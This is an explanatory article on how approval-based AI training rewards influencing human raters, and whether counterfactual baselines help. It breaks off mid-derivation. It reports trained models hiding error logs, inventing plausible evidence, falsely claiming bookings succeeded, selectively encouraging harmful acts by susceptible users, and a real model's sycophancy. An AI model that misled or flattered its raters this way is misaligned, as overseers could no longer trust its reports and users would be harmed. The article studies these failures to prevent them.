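# Counterfactual baselines in approval-based AI training and the manipulation of human raters

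## Training on human approval, and why it rewards influence over raters

In approval-based training, human raters judge what an AI system does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to earn better ratings. Developers use this method when nobody can write down a formula for success, as with a helpful answer or a good summary. Its weakness is that ratings depend on what the raters believe, so a system can improve its ratings by changing those beliefs as well as by doing better work. Counterfactual baselines are a proposed remedy that compares the result of an action with what would have happened without it. Whether they help depends on how the training works and where the raters' beliefs enter it.

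### How a system learns from ratings

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, error and reward. A policy is the rule by which a system picks what to do in a given situation, an action is what it picks, and a reward is a number that grades the result. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. Its actions are to switch the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and its policy starts out more or less random. Over many episodes the algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

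max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, but no instrument measures how helpful an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a model of human preferences to supply the reward for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to score well on its predictions. These processes ran at the same time, so contractors kept comparing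 clips of new behaviour and the reward model kept learning from their choices. An average comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a handwritten reward function.

The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Suppose that every output has a hidden score r. The probability that a person prefers output x to output y is then

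P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%. (Chess ratings work on the same principle.) Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means making −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) small on average.

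The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, as Lambert points out. The data therefore do not determine where zero lies on the scale. Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. A reward of 4 means that an output is better than one with a reward of 3, not that it did any good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy shaped by comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

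When developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, each whole answer to a prompt counts as one action and receives one reward. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting version. RLHF became famous through ChatGPT and is now one stage of training among several. In Lambert's account, developers also train models to imitate example answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Language models now supply many of the preference judgements that people used to give, so "rater" here means the person or system whose judgement provides the training signal.

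### Approval in place of goals

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, had earlier proposed a more radical use of human judgement. The Arbital version of his essay *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because this deliberation is hypothetical, Hugh does not have to rate anything, and Arthur can suppose that Hugh has hours to think, a staff of assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight.

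An agent that pursues an outcome, such as winning at chess, plays the winning move whether or not Hugh could ever see why it wins. Arthur instead plays the move that Hugh would rate best, so his decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less damage with this design. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide this, whereas an agent whose overseer is too apathetic to look closely merely does mediocre work, and people will notice. The argument is informal, and Christiano lists doubts of his own, mainly about whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour emerging inside it.

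Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences, so his approval already takes an action's expected later consequences into account. The size of the rating matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action and a fatal mistake gets the same 0 as a needless detour. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes, or by giving high ratings only to actions that were sensible given what Arthur knew.

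Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, later described a version that a programmer could write. The system carries out most of its actions without review. It occasionally submits one to a human operator, who scores it with the help of AI assistants, and the system learns to choose whatever action would score highest if reviewed. The idea is still in use. On the podcast AXRP in 2025, Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner described a training method that adds two rewards at every step, one for the result and one for a human judgement of how much sense the action makes in the long term.

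In all of this, the rater gives a number, which Christiano came to think was the wrong thing to ask for. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* starts with him imagining himself as the rater. He found that his rating of an action depended on what the system was capable of and what the alternatives had been, and that he often had no sense of how good an option was in isolation. Ratings on an absolute scale must also be sensitive enough to register small improvements and consistent enough that the same quality always gets the same mark, and these two requirements conflict. He suggested asking instead for a comparison C(a, a′), which is positive when a is better than a′ and negative when it is worse.

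If the rater's comparisons follow a consistent ranking, C(a, a′) equals V(a) − V(a′) for some value V, and training leads to the action with the highest V. If the comparisons are circular, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, training becomes a game between two copies of the system, each proposing an action. If training settles, it settles on a mixture of actions that no alternative reliably beats.

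The evidence that comparisons are easier is decent but not overwhelming. Christiano's essay relies on introspection, while Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people preferred. In practice, Lambert reports, developers commonly train on relative rankings and keep absolute ratings as side information. But ordinary RLHF compares an output with another output for the same prompt. Both may be wrong, and the preferred one may still leave the user worse off than no answer at all.

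### Two ways to a higher score

Between what a system does and the score it receives lies a chain of causes:

action → outcome → what the rater sees → what the rater believes → score

The designers want the action to raise the score through its effect on the outcome. But an action can also do so by directly affecting the steps between the outcome and the score, and nothing in the training prevents this.

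Take an agent that has to repair 100 damaged customer records. The rater cannot open the database. She sees only the agent's log, and she awards one point for every record she believes to be sound. Under one policy the agent repairs 90 records, logs ten failures and scores 90. Under another it repairs 70, deletes the error messages and scores 100. The second outcome is worse by twenty records and the score is better by ten points, so reinforcement learning moves the agent towards the second policy. Write o(a) for the outcome of action a, b for the rater's belief and u for the value she puts on what she believes. Then

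score(a) = u( b( o(a), a ) )

The AI's action affects the reward both by changing the outcome and by directly influencing the rater's judgment of it, and the second effect is what rewards influence over raters. Asking raters for comparisons does not remove this effect. A rater who sees both logs will pick the one that shows no errors, and the Bradley–Terry formula will turn her choice into a higher reward.

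Deleting the error messages hides facts from the rater. Researchers have since given formal definitions of misleading a rater. The agent could also leave the log accurate and change the rater's preferences. It might argue at length that the records of lapsed customers are not worth keeping, until she no longer minds losing them. She then believes nothing false about the records, but u has changed. The agent can also raise its score by informing her honestly. Suppose it has repaired 90 records, and the rater would have guessed 50 without any evidence. The agent attaches test results that she can check, her estimate rises to 90, and the score rises with it.

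All three actions are influence, meaning any effect of the action on the rater's beliefs or preferences, good or bad. Manipulation is influence that raises the score without a matching gain in real value, by means the rater would reject if she knew of them. This definition clearly includes deleting the messages but not attaching the test results. The argument about lapsed customers may or may not be manipulation, depending on whether it is a good argument and whether she would keep her new view once she knew why the agent had made it. A remedy that prevented the action from having any effect on the rater's beliefs or preferences would stop the deletion, but it would also remove any reason to attach the test results.

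In ordinary RLHF, the policy is trained against a reward model learned from human comparisons, so the reward for influencing raters is indirect. A misleading answer earns a high reward because similar answers misled the people who supplied the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues reported that gathering fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Fresh comparisons help when the reward model has misjudged what people would choose, but they reinforce the error when people themselves choose wrongly because an output has fooled them.

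Something similar already appears in preference data. Lambert lists sycophancy among its known biases, meaning a tendency to agree too readily with a user's stated beliefs, or to flatter them, at the expense of truth. A sycophantic answer mostly exploits an existing belief and so need not change anyone's mind, but it is rewarded for the same reason, because the score depends on what the rater believes. Lambert notes as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

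### Incentive and intention

A training objective creates an incentive to control a variable when a policy that controls it scores higher than one that does not. The system need not want anything from the rater. *Agent Incentives* (2021) makes this idea precise with causal diagrams that link a system's decision to the quantity it maximises. If a path runs from the decision through a variable to that quantity, the system may gain by controlling the variable. In the paper's example, a recommender system chooses posts to maximise clicks, and its choices change users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks. If designers instead reward it for the clicks they would predict from the opinions users held beforehand, the path through changed opinions disappears, but the system still gains by showing people content they want.

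*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that the strength of a system's incentive to influence people, which a path in a diagram does not show, depends on its power to do so. A system whose outputs barely affect anyone has little to gain by trying, but one that can easily sway people will often have reason to. An objective that is harmless in a weak system can therefore be dangerous in a more powerful one.

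*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats intent as a separate matter. It uses a definition from earlier research, under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Training can produce manipulation without such planning. Suppose the repair agent's logs vary at random in how many error messages they include. Logs with fewer error messages score higher, so the algorithm makes them more likely, and after enough updates the agent habitually leaves error messages out, without ever needing a model of the rater.

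A more capable system might also plan to influence its raters. Christiano warned in his Arbital proposal that as systems grow more sophisticated, they may find unintended ways to make the operator express approval. He thought a second AI system might rebut an attempted deception before the operator was fooled. He was less hopeful about threats, or attacks on the operator's hardware, that would make her register approval before she could consult anyone. Changing the training objective can address both habits and plans of influencing raters, to the extent that training produced them. It would do little about a system that had come to seek influence for its own reasons.

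Under one proposed change to the objective, the rater estimates how well things went after the action and how well they would have gone had the system taken no action. She then scores the action by subtracting the second estimate from the first.

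## When a rater has been misled: definitions and experiments

A rater can overestimate an AI system's work without the system having misled her. Suppose an agent that repairs customer records has done nothing yet, and she assumes from its empty log that it has fixed thirty records without logging them. She is wrong by thirty records, but nothing the agent did caused the mistake. To say that a system's behaviour misled her, we have to choose an alternative behaviour and compare her error with the error she would have made if the system had behaved that way.

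In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) define this comparison precisely for raters who see only part of what happened, a condition they call partial observability. They call the baseline behaviour the reference policy.

### True value and apparent value

Write s for everything that happens in one run of a task, and G(s) for its return, the total reward it deserves by the rater's own values. She does not see s. She sees an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what lies behind it, giving a probability to every run s′ that could have produced that log. The run then looks to her as if it were worth

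G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′

If a log could have come from a run worth 1 or a run worth −5, and the rater thinks the two are equally likely, she will estimate the work's value at −2, whichever run took place.

A policy π usually produces different runs on different occasions. The average of G over those runs is its true value, J(π), and the average of G_obs is its apparent value, J_obs(π). Standard RLHF treats the raters' comparisons as though the raters had seen everything, so it trains the system towards the policy with the highest apparent value.

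The rater's mistake about a single run is either an overestimation error or an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A bar marks the average over a policy's runs, as in Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Both averages can be positive at once, because the rater may be too generous about some runs and too harsh about others.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two faults. A policy π exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy π_ref when

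Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

That is, the rater overestimates it more, and it looks better to her. A policy exhibits *overjustification* when

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

In overjustification, the rater underestimates the agent's work less, but the work itself is worse. The paper gives the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but nobody has planned the next week. The repair agent's test results would count as overjustification only if producing them took so much effort that the work as a whole came out worse.

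Neither definition mentions intention, so a policy can meet them whether or not it plans. They also leave out some ways a system can influence a rater. In this model, the rater's values are fixed, which excludes the agent that argues her out of caring about lapsed customers. What she sees depends only on the state of the world, which also excludes a system that tells her how things went.

### Why at least one fault must appear

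The main theorem compares a policy π_obs, which maximizes apparent value but not true value, with a policy π\*, which maximizes true value but not apparent value. By this theorem, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

This follows from the definitions in a few steps. For any run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for any policy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

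π_obs looks better than π\* but is worse, so apparent value minus true value is larger for π_obs. This means the rater must either overestimate π_obs more than π\* or underestimate it less. If she overestimates it more, both conditions for deceptive inflation hold, since π_obs also looks better. If she underestimates it less, both conditions for overjustification hold, since π_obs is also worse.

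The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes that the rater chooses between runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the return she expects from each, and that the learning algorithm has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues admit that people do not compute expected returns this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic, since real raters would probably do no better. The rater also does not know which policy she is rating. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects, J_obs would equal J and the system would have nothing to exploit.

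### Hiding an error message

In the paper's first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA as well is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, which would hide a failure from the rater. The rater would dislike a hidden failure more than an open one, by an amount r. After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message that the drivers installed correctly, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

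Two probabilities decide what happens. One is the chance p that the CUDA installation succeeds. The other, p_hide, is the rater's suspicion, on seeing a log that mentions only the drivers, that the agent has hidden a failure. (She is equally suspicious of a completely empty log.) With p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1, the formulas of Lang and colleagues give these values:

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation Ē⁺ | Underestimation Ē⁻ |
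|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install both, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install both, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy. It yields 11 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of 3.5, and the rater can see which outcome occurred. Discarding errors yields 11 or −5, for an average of 3. But when the installation fails under this policy, the rater sees a log showing only the drivers. She considers a hidden failure worth −5 and an early stop worth 1 equally likely, so she estimates the value at −2. The policy's apparent value is therefore the average of 11 and −2, which is 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Relative to the best policy, this is deceptive inflation, because overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 and apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5.

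A more suspicious rater removes this incentive. Once p_hide exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here, hiding a failure looks worse to her than admitting it. Lang and colleagues checked this threshold by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices and computing the best policy for each. The policy switched exactly at the predicted threshold. This confirms the arithmetic in a very small simulated environment but is little evidence about how people behave.

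A rater's suspicion can also lead to a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and p_hide is 0.9. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater reads the short log as a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that fails nine times in ten, because an open failure is the only way to show that the agent is not hiding one. This is overjustification, since underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0 but true value also falls, from 1 to −2.5.

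### What changes if the reference is inaction

Lang and colleagues loosely describe the reference policy as what the system would have done without some intervention. The intervention they have in mind is restricting the rater's view, so they use the truly optimal policy as their reference. This policy differs from inaction, which has a true value of 0 in the table. The optimal policy attempts the installation and logs errors, for a true value of 3.5.

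The definitions work with any reference policy, including inaction. Relative to inaction, the policy that discards errors still exhibits deceptive inflation, since its overestimation is 1.5 compared with 0 and its apparent value is 4.5 compared with −3. But the guarantee no longer holds, because the proof relies on π_obs being truly worse than the reference, and a policy can be worse than the best policy while still being better than inaction.

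A fault can then escape notice, as in a case that Lang and colleagues do not work through. If r stays at 1 and p_hide at 0.9, but the chance of success rises to 0.3, RLHF still selects the attempt with full logging, whose true value is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × (−4) = 0.5. Stopping after the drivers would be worth 1, so the attempt is overjustification relative to the optimal policy. Relative to doing nothing, it is neither fault, because 0.5 is more than 0 and the rater makes no error about the attempt. The comparison with inaction therefore does not show the half point that the agent gives up to reassure the rater.

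Using inaction as the baseline can also cause good work to be classified as deceptive. Suppose the agent repairs 90 customer records and the rater believes it repaired 91, an overestimate of one. If the agent had done nothing and she had known this, she would have made no error. Overestimation and apparent value are both higher than they would have been under inaction, so the agent's behavior counts as deceptive inflation, even though it repaired 90 records and misrepresented one.

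Inaction can also mislead a rater. In the paper's second example, the agent installs Python, a programming language, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for it. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so when the log shows only Python, the rater cannot tell whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, RLHF selects the policy that installs Python and stops. The rater credits this policy with 4.5 points for NumPy, which it never installed. Relative to the optimal policy, which attempts the installation, this is deceptive inflation. But if "no action" means stopping after Python is installed, the selected policy is also the reference policy, so comparing the two shows no inflation.

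Inaction has the advantage that developers can at least try to specify it. The optimal policy works as a baseline in a proof, where nobody has to find it, but developers who knew the optimal policy would not need ratings to train towards it.

### Experiments with human evaluators

An experiment needs a reference policy that researchers can run, usually the same model before it trained on ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with real people. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve set problems. Both were small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters each.

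For the questions, the researchers trained separate versions of the model against two reward models. One was task-specific and trained on human evaluations of arguments, and the other was general and trained on public votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked a program with two or three easy tests.

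They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output, and both were paid more for correct judgements.

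| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column matters most because Wen and colleagues calculated it only on items that both versions got wrong. Neither version deserved approval on those items, so the rise must come from how the outputs looked. The evaluators also took no less care. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

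Judging by the evaluators' comments and the outputs, the trained model invented evidence that sounded relevant, while the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model also argued for one answer throughout instead of drifting between the two. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass every test the evaluators thought of.

One figure allows a rough comparison with no action. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people who had read its argument were wrong 58.5% of the time. If they had ignored the argument and guessed between the two answers, they would have been wrong half the time.

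The relevance of this evidence to ordinary RLHF is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short during training. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. So the model could rarely determine the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it. When Chandna and colleagues trained a model with the original code, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

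Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for the questions with the general reward, giving both models the full passage and switching to a newer model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly changed, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which had been the sign of trouble in the original. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result. They had computing time for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They also found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

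The critique undermines the claim that a standard training process produced the effect, but not the human measurements, which showed that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Wen and colleagues built, apparently by accident, an extreme case of partial observability, in which the judge could reward only plausibility. Once the judge could see the facts, answering correctly became the easier way to get a high score. That fits the theorem, which applies only where the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, and it suggests that how often they differ in practice depends heavily on what the rater can see.

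### Targeting the users who can be swayed

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had co-led an experiment that found manipulation after training on ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from users instead of paid annotators. Another language model simulated the users and supplied the feedback, and the training method needed only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each conversation. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely.

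One of the four settings closely resembles the software installation. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool, which the user cannot see, returns an error. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it was claiming that the booking had gone through or questioning whether the trip was a good idea.

In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The problem here is what the user approves of. The user need not have a false belief about what the chatbot did, so this case may fall outside the definitions of Lang and colleagues.

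The researchers thought it unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement of this kind, so they varied the share who did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the untrained model. An average over all users would not reveal the problem either.

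Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the behaviour. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the screening model was less able to recognise as harmful.

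These results show that an optimiser will find harmful ways to win approval when they exist. Williams and colleagues tested no real users, so the results cannot show how many would give approval in this way. The results also don't carry over directly to paid annotators. A model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

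### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI provided an example with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

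The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

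This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away, and it made several changes at once, so the size of the signal's contribution is unknown. It is also unclear how far the model changed anyone's beliefs rather than agreeing with what they already thought. Still, OpenAI describes the same mechanism that Williams and colleagues had simulated the year before, this time in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

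Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with a small group of users. The new model did well on measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in its training. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and the company relied on the users' ratings.

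## Scoring an action by its difference from no action

Subtracting the rater's estimate for inaction from her estimate for the action gives the difference score:

D(a) = estimated outcome after action a − estimated outcome without it

An assistant that takes charge of a healthy server and leaves it healthy gets a high mark under ordinary rating but about zero under this rule. The lower score seems a fairer measure of what the assistant contributed, but fairer scoring does not by itself change what a system learns. If the rater subtracts the same number whatever the system does, the best behaviour is the same with or without the subtraction. The subtraction can therefore change the incentive to mislead her only if the system's actions can change the number she subtracts.

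### Subtracting a number that the action cannot change

Suppose a rater would give three possible actions ratings of 8, 7 and 4, and would rate inaction at 6. The difference scores are then 2, 1 and −2. The order of the actions and the gaps between their scores are unchanged, so a system that picks the highest-scoring action makes the same choice with either set of scores.

This also holds for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models on rewards. Such a method samples an action, looks at its reward R(a), and adjusts the policy's parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward. On average, the parameters move along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which the expected reward J rises fastest:

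∇J = E[ R(a) ∇ log π(a) ]

Taking a fixed number b off every reward changes this average by −E[b ∇ log π(a)], which is zero:

E[ b ∇ log π(a) ] = b Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b Σₐ ∇π(a)

= b ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The top line uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The bottom line follows because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for any parameters. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give this proof for a b that may vary between situations. For language models, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, state that b may depend on the prompt and on anything else that is independent of the sampled answer given the prompt.

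Engineers subtract a number called a variance-reduction baseline from the reward because it makes learning less noisy. For example, a policy might choose with equal probability between two answers, one worth 12 and the other worth 10, and have only one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the better answer. The correct average update is +0.5. Without a baseline, trying the better answer gives an update of +6 and trying the worse one gives −5. These average to +0.5, but each is far from that average. If 11 is subtracted from both rewards, either trial gives exactly +0.5.

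Current algorithms differ mainly in how they compute b. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. That average technically breaks the condition, since it includes the reward of the answer being scored. *Le Critique* (2026) explains why this does little harm. With K answers in the group, the result is (K − 1)/K times what it would be if the average left that answer out.

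*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the principle by replacing GRPO's average with a constant. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, so the model learned only from its right answers when the constant was 0 and only from its wrong answers when it was 1. Both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO. The paper cites an earlier study that found learning from wrong answers worked better, so practical runs do not always match the theory.

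They might not, because the proof covers only the average update, not the path a particular run takes. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the noise in the gradient and the shape of the objective do not fully determine how this kind of learning proceeds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that, for one class of algorithm, the usual baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, and that the variance is unbounded with or without it. A baseline might therefore affect whether a run ever discovers a manipulative action, but it would not change the reward for that action.

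The closest thing to a difference score in published language-model training is the "contrastive reward" of Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled several answers to each prompt from the starting model and scored them with the reward model. During training, they subtracted the average of those scores from the reward of each new answer. In four tests that combined judgments from GPT-4 and human annotators, the resulting models' win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded their loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points.

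Those starting answers depend only on the prompt, so subtracting their reward doesn't change the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that, in RLHF with the usual penalty on drifting from the starting model, adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The gains must therefore come from how training proceeds. Shen and colleagues also suggest that the subtraction helps by shrinking the reward on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But if a reward model makes random mistakes, the average gap in reward between good and bad answers shrinks by the same factor without any subtraction.

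They measured general quality, not manipulation, and their baseline was another answer rather than the inaction that a difference score uses. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a rater's own estimate of the difference from inaction and then measured manipulation.

### Difference rewards in teams of agents

Researchers on multi-agent systems have used the same comparison for decades to solve a different problem. When a hundred agents share one reward, the reward is a poor indication of whether any one agent's action helped, because it changes mostly with what the other ninety-nine do.

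Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call the shared reward the world utility, G, and give each agent a private one:

U = β [ G(everyone's actions) − D(the other agents' actions) ]

Here β is a scaling factor, and D can be any function that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. A change of action then raises U exactly when it raises G, so an agent that pursues its private reward never works against the team. A system with this property is called "factored".

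One choice of D is the value G would have had if the agent had taken some fixed action instead. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* likens the resulting reward to the change in world utility if the agent "had never existed", and names it the Wonderful Life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have become without him. Suppose three delivery robots together deliver 30 parcels, and would deliver 22 if one of them stayed in the depot. That robot's reward is the difference, 8. If it finds a route that raises the total by 2, to 32, its reward also rises by 2, to 10.

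The system stays factored whichever fixed action the designer chooses, but the choice affects how clearly each agent's score reflects its own contribution. Tumer and Wolpert derive a version with a clearer signal, the Aristocrat utility, which compares an agent's action with the average over the actions it might have taken. The choice of fixed action has larger consequences with human raters.

They tried these rewards on a problem in which each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a group. The goal is a group whose errors average out to nearly zero. With 100 devices, agents trained on the shared reward struggled to learn, while those trained on the Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, agents trained on the Aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than a simple search.

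Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the idea to neural networks with an algorithm they call COMA. They begin from the difference reward

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

where s is the state, u is everyone's actions, u⁻ᵃ is the actions of everyone except agent a, and cᵃ is a default action for that agent. Whatever raises Dᵃ also raises the true reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent a does. They saw two practical obstacles. Computing the subtracted term usually takes a simulator that can replay the same moment with a different action, and a good default action can be hard to choose.

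COMA avoids both by training a critic, a network that predicts the team's return from the state and all the agents' actions. For each agent, it holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the critic's average prediction over that agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. Foerster and colleagues prove that this baseline does not change the expected gradient, by the argument given above.

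COMA was tested on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its immediate surroundings. In the four scenarios, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of its games on average, while the same system with an ordinary baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. In the hardest scenario, a simple handwritten rule did better than COMA, winning 63%.

The critic has to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and it has only experience to go on. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) points out that COMA's baseline is accurate assuming each agent has tried each action often enough in the current situation. A human rater who has rarely seen a server left alone faces a similar difficulty.

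A larger difference is that a system can persuade a human rater to lower her estimate of the alternative, because she forms that estimate after reading what the system has written. An agent in StarCraft cannot lower the critic's estimate through persuasion.

### When the rater is wrong

The effect of her mistakes follows from a short derivation, which applies ordinary algebra and does not rest on an experiment. Let V(a) be the true value of what happens after action a, and V(0) the true value of what would have happened without it. Let m(a) be her error about the outcome and n(a) her error about the no-action outcome. Then

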